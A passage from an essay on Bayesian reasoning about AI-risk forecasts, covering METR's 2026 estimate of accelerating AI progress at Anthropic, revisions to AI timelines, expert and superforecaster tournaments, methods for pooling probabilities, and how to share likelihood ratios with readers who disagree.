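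The measurement depends on how METR does the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

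Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anyone who updates on the report is therefore relying largely on METR's judgement.

The report still mattered a great deal to the AI Futures Project, for two reasons. If progress is already twice as fast, every later milestone comes sooner, even if the pace never increases again. And if AI is causing most of the acceleration, better AI should speed up research further, which would produce better AI even sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's report the biggest single source of their revision, though not the only one. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

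They estimate that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. This is consistent with METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate is about 0.7. In *AI 2027*, AI-driven acceleration reaches that level five months later. In August the same group had found that actual progress was slower than in the scenario, but that comparison covered many measures, and this one covers only how much AI speeds up research.

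Other evidence from the same month points to a slower pace. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a metric similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its own models' rate of improvement. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. He also says OpenAI's figures for tasks completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* would predict. Naam and METR could both be right, since he is discussing messy work and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, but a forecast of when AI will replace researchers has to account for the messy work too.

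### Had Kokotajlo given it a 4% chance?

Kokotajlo's group ran its forecasting model with each member's settings. The most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo had put the chance of the observed acceleration at about 4%, but the figure in the original post is an upper limit on a model's output and covers only the part of the acceleration that AI caused.

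The distinction matters because Kokotajlo doesn't simply adopt the model's output. In December he kept some weight on his intuition that the automated coder was less than five years away. By August he accepted the model's dates for that milestone with only small adjustments. His own credence in such a speed-up may therefore have been close to 4%, but the number in the post isn't enough to establish that.

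If he did believe it, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to get from 4% to even odds. A report like METR's would have to be 24 times as probable if AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 as it would be if the true figure were lower. The report alone probably doesn't justify such a large move, because METR says its estimate could be off in either direction, and the estimate falls to 1.1 under some choices of method. The move makes more sense if the forecasters also had other evidence or had decided that the 4% was a mistake.

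### Mowshowitz's charge

Mowshowitz thinks the earlier forecasts were mistaken. He writes that many of the November revisions look like "people fixing their failure to update previously". In an earlier post on thezvi, he says that major updates in response to METR's report are probably wise, but show that the person was mistaken before. He made only minor updates himself.

Mowshowitz's argument relies on the rule that people shouldn't wait for news they already expect before changing their forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. About six weeks before METR's report, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Mowshowitz asks what people thought METR would find inside the company. If they expected it to confirm what Anthropic was saying, they should have changed their forecasts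 before its report came out.

Revenue growth was another early sign. In May, Todd (2026) reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had long been growing much faster than OpenAI. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster than before.

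One reply is that a company's claim about its own progress is different evidence from an outsider's finding. Anthropic might have talked about rapid acceleration whether or not it was happening, in which case its statements have a likelihood ratio close to 1. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. A forecaster who discounted such surveys in the summer and then changed their forecast once METR had seen the internal data was treating both sources sensibly.

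Some of the information also wasn't public. Mowshowitz grants that one could argue from released models alone that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR added unreleased Anthropic models. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The lack of public information is a better defense for ordinary readers than for professional forecasters, who could have guessed that the companies had better models in-house and allowed for it.

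The forecasters may also have changed their minds before they said so. The AI Futures Project published its previous dates on 16 August and planned to update them about once a quarter. The Opus 5.5 estimate appeared between the two posts. The single large change a reader sees between August and November may have been several smaller ones. For example, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could have passed through 2029 in September without anyone outside the group knowing.

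A large revision doesn't by itself prove an earlier error either. If Kokotajlo's 4% was reasonable, he should still expect to be this surprised, and to move a long way, about one time in 25. The belief-movement test can't settle the matter, because his November revision on whether there will be a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 passes it automatically. He gave that a 50% chance before the report, and any single revision from 50% has equal movement and uncertainty reduction. Going to 80%, for instance, gives 0.09 for both.

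The charge is more convincing as a claim about the whole community. METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Their shared surprise may reflect a few people's caution, repeated by others, because they read one another's work. In August, for example, Kokotajlo had assumed that AI's boost to coding was growing more slowly than Anthropic's surveys implied, partly because he was deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. The surprise is therefore weaker evidence that nobody could have seen the acceleration coming than it would be if many careful people had missed it independently.

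Mowshowitz doesn't think everyone should now move as far as the AI Futures Project has. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. An analyst embarrassed about moving too little in the summer could easily move too far in November.

### When the model is the problem

The AI Futures Project responded to METR's report partly by filtering its existing model. It kept the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026 and discarded the rest, just as the analyst discarded the 76 futures without incidents. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later because the futures had to match a slower rise.

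Filtering is ordinary Bayesian updating, and its result is only as reliable as the model. Fewer than 4% of the futures generated with Kokotajlo's settings had a speed-up of at least 1.7, so the February date depends on outcomes that the model's builders had considered unlikely. If they left something important out, the surviving futures may match METR's number for the wrong reasons. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Lifland and colleagues later looked for reasons the model had been wrong, but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

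A surprise should reduce trust in a model when a rival model gave the event a much higher probability. Suppose a forecaster has 80% confidence in a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% in a rival that gave it 40%. Multiplying her confidence in each model by the chance it gave the speed-up yields 3.2% for the first and 8% for the rival. When the speed-up occurs, her confidence in the first model therefore falls from 80% to 29% (3.2/11.2). If the rival had given the speed-up a 5% chance, her confidence would have fallen only to 76%, and she could reasonably have called the speed-up bad luck and kept the model.

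She should also check the measurement before she doubts the model. In this example, her confidence in the first model falls from 80% to 29% only if she is certain the speed-up is real. It should fall much less if she thinks there is an even chance that METR has overestimated the speed-up and nothing unusual has happened.

Finding the assumption that failed helps a forecaster update. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a specific example. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long. That error explains some of the author's other failed predictions, and correcting it changes the forecast in a way that other people can follow.

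In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back by years, largely because its new model predicted that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In November 2026 METR's report contradicted the model on almost exactly that point. A reader who had kept the group's April 2025 dates as a prior would have been less surprised by the report. The older model may have been right by luck, since the group thought it represented the speedup crudely. But when a forecaster replaces a published position because of a new model rather than new evidence, the old position is worth keeping as a rival hypothesis.

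The analyst can run a similar check on her own calculation. She gave the incidents a 60% chance in catastrophe futures and a 20% chance in others. If she had given them 1% and a third of 1%, she would still have arrived at 25%, but those figures would have implied only a 1 in 250 chance of seeing the incidents at all. She could not detect this problem from the 25% alone, because Bayes' rule compares only the possibilities she has listed. Before publishing the 25%, she would need to ask whether some possibility she left out would have made the incidents unsurprising.

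## Using other experts' forecasts as a starting point

An analyst who distrusts her own forecast, or has never settled on one, can use someone else's as her prior. If she had published nothing in January 2025, for example, she could start from the median forecast of an expert panel and count only the evidence that arrived after the panel answered. She wouldn't have to reconstruct how years of reading had shaped her own opinion, but she would adopt the panel's mistakes along with its knowledge.

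A weather forecaster's number is safe to use as a starting point if it rains on about 30% of the days when he gives a 30% chance of rain. This is easy to check because the answer comes within a day and there are hundreds of days to count. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe this way. The closest thing to a test is a 2022 tournament in which the same people forecast both events a few years away and the risk of human extinction by 2100.

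### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

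The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Participants could also earn money by writing persuasive explanations.

The medians below come from a summary of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute. Catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

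| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The analyst's question, about extinction or mass death by 2100, is close to the tournament's question about catastrophe. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise her estimate to 6.1% if she starts from the superforecasters' 2.13%, and to 29% if she starts from the experts' 12%. She no longer has to choose between her own two numbers, but she faces a similar choice between the two groups' forecasts.

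The debate didn't settle the question for her, because few participants changed their minds over its four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

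Participants gave more ordinary reasons in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users who often took over a week to give feedback. Another doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such complex topics. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

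The experts may also have been unusual to begin with. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been interested in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 12% is the median forecast of only 30 AI experts, so it may depend heavily on who was willing to spend months debating existential risk.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

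| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts were better on all four, though even they gave the gold medal about a 1 in 12 chance. Faster progress in language models would raise all four scores, so the four surprises weren't independent.

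The superforecasters were sometimes closer than the experts on other topics. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. So the errors about AI don't show that superforecasters always underestimate new technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

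Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such algorithms. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend. A panel's median is therefore usually a better starting point for an analyst than one member's forecast.

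### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an analyst who starts from them has to update on everything that has happened in AI since. The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent numbers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, so the hack of Hugging Face in July would still count as new evidence.

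The survey used the tournament's threshold for catastrophe and asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
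| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional forecasts let the analyst use the experts' view of how dangerous fast progress would be without accepting their view of how likely it is. If she gives rapid progress a 30% chance and, for simplicity, treats every other outcome as slow, her prior for 2100 is 30% of 10% plus 70% of 2%, or 4.4%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60% because of METR's findings at Anthropic, the figure becomes 6.8%. That figure already accounts for what the findings imply about speed, so she shouldn't multiply her odds for it again.

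The superforecasters in the survey gave an event of this size much lower probabilities, with medians of 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. The 2100 figure is close to the 2.13% from 2022, despite the developments that surprised forecasters in between, but the two panels had different members. Yet the superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, while the experts gave 62%. Both groups think AI will probably do serious harm, but they disagree about whether the harm could grow to hundreds of millions of deaths.

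The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, the median expert in the LEAP survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

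Someone who borrows 2050 as "the experts' median" will start too early, because that date assumes AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

The same survey asked how long AI's time horizon on software tasks would be, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. METR published a figure of just over three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

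People who follow AI closely have had mixed results too. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made for 2025. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecasts were:

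| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

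The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but were worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

The revenue error shows the danger of starting from an outdated figure. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Tripling the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion, so a more recent figure would have helped, but they would still have underestimated how fast revenue grew.

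### Why short-term accuracy is weak evidence about extinction

Since the superforecasters gave only 2.3% to the maths result, it is tempting to discard their estimate of extinction and adopt the experts'. Their miss is a good reason to distrust their AGI dates, but dates explain only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with what the same people had said without that assumption:

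| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The experts' odds of extinction were about nine times the superforecasters' at first, and still about six times once both groups assumed AGI. The comparison isn't exact, because the two questions worded extinction slightly differently. Superforecasters who had predicted the gold medal perfectly might still have thought extinction very unlikely, because they doubted that a highly capable AI would want to kill everyone or be able to. Some arguments in the tournament, for example, were that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

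Superforecasters' good record doesn't show that their low estimates of AI risk are right. They earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Expecting little change often works on such questions, as the success of the no-change algorithm suggests, but a forecaster with that habit would look accurate right up to a catastrophe. Within the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

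Waiting to see which forecasters are right won't help much. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that humanity's survival to 2100 would barely distinguish the two groups' forecasts. Suppose the analyst thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right estimate of extinction risk. These imply survival chances of 97% and 99.62%, so if people are still here in 2100, her confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 50.7%. Events before then may not be much more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that paired worried forecasters with sceptics. It reports that one of the best questions that will resolve by 2030 should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

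Reciprocal scoring was meant to provide an earlier signal, and it favours the lower estimates. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put extinction by 2100 at 0.088%. The top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, but that group was only five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters beat the experts mainly by predicting one another's answers, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. Nobody knows yet whether people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events 75 years away.

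### How much depends on the question

An expert's forecast also depends on the wording of the question. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but put the 50% date for full automation of every occupation at 2116.

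An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the survey's forecast dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart. Respondents may have been thinking of the slow spread of technology when they read "occupation", even though the question was about what would be feasible. By comparison, a year of rapid AI progress had moved the date for tasks by only 13 years since the previous survey, and the date for occupations by 48. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the two questions had also produced very different answers before 2023.

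Estimates of extinction risk can shift even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Commenters on the tournament disagreed about how much this would apply to experts. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for people who already had considered views or were used to working with probabilities, but the tournament hadn't tested that. People with no settled view, like many members of the public, have the most reason to worry about this effect when they turn a vague feeling into a prior.

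A question's wording can also change which event a number describes. One LEAP question asked what panelists would say about the speed of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities of slow or rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*). The expected share of panelists who call progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability that it is rapid. For example, a panelist who is certain that progress will be borderline might expect 30% of her colleagues to call it rapid, without giving rapid progress a 30% chance.

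*A major flaw* criticises the same question for offering only three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid, without a "none of these" option. A respondent who expects AI to do less than the "slow" scenario describes still has to divide her probability among those three. An analyst should therefore read the original question, not only the headline result, before using a panel's number.

### An expert's number as testimony

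So far, the analyst has replaced her own prior with the expert's number. She could instead keep her prior and treat his number as evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Peter Morris set out this approach in the 1970s and Dennis Lindley developed it further. Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed it in 1986, alongside other ways to combine opinions.

Suppose a reader thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, and an expert tells her it is 20%. If she thinks he would have a 30% chance of giving a number like that in a world heading for catastrophe and a 15% chance in any other, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 2, and she moves to 3.9%. If he is a gloomy person who would say 20% whatever the facts were, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 2%. If she had adopted his number as her prior, she would have been at 20% in both cases.

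With a weather forecaster, she could estimate these chances by counting how often he predicts rain before wet days and before dry ones. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe. But if she knows where the expert started, she can work out how far his evidence moved him:

likelihood ratio = expert's current odds ÷ expert's starting odds

This is the right ratio if he updated correctly and none of his evidence overlaps with hers. His 20% can then mean very different things:

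| Expert started at | Expert is now at | Likelihood ratio | Analyst moves from 2% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 12.25 | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.25 | 4.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 2% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.375 | 0.8% |

If they started with the same prior, she gets the same result whether she treats his number as testimony or adopts it. If he started at 40%, what he learned lowered his estimate, so she should lower hers too, even though his is ten times as high.

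She can also correct for his habits in weighing evidence. If she thinks he overreacts to it and multiplies his odds by the square of the right factor, she takes the square root of the ratio. In the first row, this reduces the ratio from 12.25 to 3.5, and she ends at 6.7%.

Treating an expert's forecast as testimony is better than adopting it as a prior when the forecaster has good reasons for her own prior and knows something about how the expert formed his view. Often she won't know this, because experts rarely publish their starting points. Adopting the forecast makes more sense if the expert has considered everything she has and more, and she has no reason to prefer her starting point to his. In either case, she should find out whom he deferred to, because people who defer to one another in a circle can mistake borrowed opinions for new evidence.

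### Two ways to average

To treat several experts' numbers as testimony, the analyst would have to estimate how much of their evidence overlaps. Most people take an average instead, but there is more than one way to average probabilities. The forecaster who combined his own 42.22% with the superforecasters' 0.88% used linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.4%

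Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. This is the compromise suggested earlier for two sides that can't agree on a prior. His two odds are about 1 to 113 and 1 to 1.37, and their geometric mean, using the same weights as before, is about 1 to 19, or 4.9%. The choice of rule alone therefore changes his estimate by a factor of 3.5.

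Linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the sources' probabilities, is correct if each weight is the chance that the source has the right probability. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the right probability is 0.88% and a 40% chance that it is 42.22% should assign a probability of 17.4%.

Linear pooling also keeps the probabilities of separate outcomes consistent with their total. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction and 1% to mass death without extinction, while another gives 40% and 10%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 20.5% and 5.5%. These add up to 26%, which is also the average of the experts' totals, 2% and 50%. If the analyst instead averages the log-odds for each outcome, she gets 7.6% and 3.2%, which add up to 10.8%, but averaging the log-odds of the totals gives 12.5%.

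The main argument for log-odds pooling is that it works better with Bayes' rule. Suppose evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 arrives. The analyst can pool the two forecasts and then update, or update each forecast and then pool them:

| Method | Linear | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 39% | 13% |
| Update first, then pool | 29% | 13% |

The order of pooling and updating matters with linear pooling, unless the weights are also updated, but not with log-odds pooling. Someone at 42.22% should have found the evidence less surprising than someone at 0.88%, so seeing it is a reason to trust the higher forecast more. If the weights are the chances that each forecaster is right, the lower forecast's weight should fall from 60% to about 45% and the higher one's should rise from 40% to about 55%. Updating first then gives 39%, the same as pooling first.

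The rules also treat very small probabilities differently. If the superforecasters had said 0.0001% instead of 0.88%, linear pooling would still give 16.9%, because the 42.22% forecast keeps 40% of the weight. Log-odds pooling would give about 0.02%. That makes sense if superforecasters can tell a one in a million risk from a one in 100 risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it would take an enormous number of forecasts to verify this ability. A single overconfident expert can greatly lower the log-odds average, and one who says exactly zero makes it zero.

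Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with strong records, pooled six members' estimates of the risk that AI would produce a precursor to an existential catastrophe. The estimates were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published a combined figure of 9.7%, which matches the result of averaging the log-odds. The arithmetic mean would have been 17.3%, and the median 13%. Someone who uses only the 9.7% as a starting point wouldn't know how widely the members disagreed, or that another standard way of combining their estimates would have nearly doubled the result.

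An average of experts' forecasts can't go above the highest forecast or below the lowest, even when the evidence calls for it. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, each sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and both report 25%. Any average of their forecasts is 25%, which is right if they saw the same evidence. But if their evidence was independent, the analyst should combine both likelihood ratios and reach 50%.

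## Which prior persuades a reader who disagrees

When the analyst publishes her conclusion, her readers face the same problem she had with the experts' forecasts, because they can't tell from the conclusion alone which way to move their own estimates. Suppose a reader puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and learns that her estimate is now 25%. If she started at 10%, he should move up to 2.9%, but if she started at 50%, he should move down to 0.3%.

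The analyst and her reader can't expect to reach agreement just by comparing conclusions, either, because they have different priors. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people must have the same posterior once their posteriors are common knowledge between them, but his proof assumes that they have the same prior. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls this assumption "problematic".

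### Jane, James and the coin

Salamon and Rayhawk, in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, suggest that people tell each other how strong their evidence is instead of where they ended up. In their example, Jane and James want to know whether a coin is unfair. Both start with a 20% probability that it is, and they know that an unfair coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each head therefore multiplies the odds of an unfair coin by 1.5 (75% divided by 50%), and each tail halves them. Jane and James flip the coin five times each, in private:

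| | Flips | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 5 heads | 7.6 | 65% |
| James | 4 heads, 1 tail | 2.5 | 39% |
| Both together | 9 heads, 1 tail | 19 | 83% |

If they shared only their posteriors, they might settle on the average, 52%. Jane might even take James's 39% as a sign that the coin is fair and lower her estimate. But he started at 20%, so his flips are evidence that it is unfair, and the right answer is higher than either of their estimates. Multiplying their posterior odds gives 55%, which is also too low because it counts the 20% prior twice.

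Salamon and Rayhawk apply the same idea to opinions about people. If someone says that Jack is fairly but not extremely smart, it helps to ask whether she has seen signs of his limits or assumes that most people aren't extremely smart. The analyst could ask a similar question of a reader who puts AI risk at 1%. The reader may have found evidence that AI is safe, or he may have seen some worrying evidence and still be at 1% because he started much lower.

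Salamon and Rayhawk warn that multiplying likelihood ratios can make people far too confident if their evidence overlaps. It can also make them too cautious, as a commenter on their post showed. Suppose two friends each toss a fair coin in private and see heads. They want to know whether both coins landed heads, which had a 25% chance beforehand. Each friend was certain to see heads if both coins landed heads and had a 1 in 3 chance otherwise, so each has a ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 50%. Multiplying the two ratios raises it only to 75%, but if the friends tell each other what they saw, they will be certain. The analyst should therefore describe her evidence as well as rate its strength, because the reader may be able to combine it with his own in ways he couldn't if he had only her ratio.

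### Can a reader check a likelihood ratio?

A likelihood ratio for AI evidence is also a matter of opinion. In the forum discussion of minimum wages mentioned earlier, one commenter objected that likelihood ratios are harder to test than forecasts. A forecaster can count how often the events she gave a 70% chance have happened, but nobody can run that test on the chance that economists would approve of minimum wages if minimum wages did harm.

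Even a good record of predicting the evidence wouldn't solve this problem. In January 2025 the analyst gave serious incidents a 24% chance. Given enough similar forecasts, a reader could check whether she predicts incidents well, but very different ratios are consistent with the same 24%:

| Chance of incidents in catastrophe futures | Chance in other futures | Overall chance | Likelihood ratio |
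|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| 60% | 20% | 24% | 3 |
| 96% | 16% | 24% | 6 |

The ratio may also depend on priors she hasn't mentioned. Suppose she thinks incidents have an 80% chance if catastrophe will come from AI pursuing its own goals, and a 20% chance if it will come from people misusing AI. She gets her 60% by considering the first kind twice as likely as the second. A reader who accepts the 80% and 20% but considers misuse twice as likely would get 40%, and his ratio would be 2 instead of 3.

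These objections apply at least as strongly to her posterior, which combines the same ratio with a prior. If she publishes the judgements behind the ratio, the reader can replace the ones he rejects. If he thinks incidents had a 40% chance in safe futures instead of 20%, his ratio is 1.5 and his probability rises from 1% to 1.5%.

### Her view, his view or a sceptic's

Some readers will want to see the whole calculation, including the prior. If the analyst starts from her published estimate of 10%, readers can see that she changed her mind and by how much. Her change of mind is most informative when the evidence goes against the view she is known for. Suppose a reader thinks that a well-known optimist who found alarming evidence would admit it 30% of the time, and that one who found none would report alarm only 5% of the time. An alarmed report then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of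 the optimist having found alarming evidence. A reassuring report has a ratio of only 0.74 (70% divided by 95%), because the reader expected it either way.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, disputes the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods, everyone will die. The reviewer at first gave a 70% chance that such an AI would be able to kill everyone. He raised this to 80% when he learned that advanced models, which he had thought could run only in data centres, might soon run on a personal computer. The correction raised his overall estimate only from about 2.3% to 2.6%, but it weakened his own case, so readers have little reason to suspect him of bias in making it.

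Writers can exaggerate this kind of movement by choosing which old position to start from. If the analyst once put the risk at 1%, she could present herself as a former sceptic who moved from 1% to 25%. The incidents she describes would then appear to have a likelihood ratio of 33, although most of the change happened before them. Readers also hear more from people who changed their minds than from people who saw the same evidence and didn't.

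She could instead start from the reader's 1% and show him that the evidence should take him to 2.9%. He then has to dispute the evidence or accept the result. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, does something similar in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He argues that by the reviewer's "own lights", including his respect for experts who are more worried, the reviewer should be closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which the review puts at about 10%. He doesn't ask the reviewer to adopt MIRI's pessimism.

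This approach fails if the reader's 1% already reflects the evidence. If he has followed the news since January 2025, the analyst would be asking him to count the incidents twice. The approach can also make an indefensible number look reasonable. A reader who started at one in a million would end at three in a million, and could think the analyst approves of ignoring the problem.

A writer who doesn't know her readers can start from the prior of an imaginary sceptic. In the 1990s the statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues proposed this for clinical trials. Before seeing the results, researchers write down the prior of someone who expects the treatment to do nothing and gives it only a 5% chance of working as well as its developers hope. If the results convince even this person, they should convince most doctors.

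Suppose the developers hope that a drug will raise survival by 10 percentage points. The sceptical prior is a bell curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of about 6 points, which leaves a 5% chance of a gain above 10. The trial then finds a gain of 10 points, with a standard error of 4. Bayes' rule takes a weighted average of the sceptic's zero and the trial's 10, and gives the trial 70% of the weight because it is more precise. The sceptic now expects a gain of 7 points and is 98% sure that the drug helps, but sees only an 18% chance that it helps at least as much as the developers hoped.

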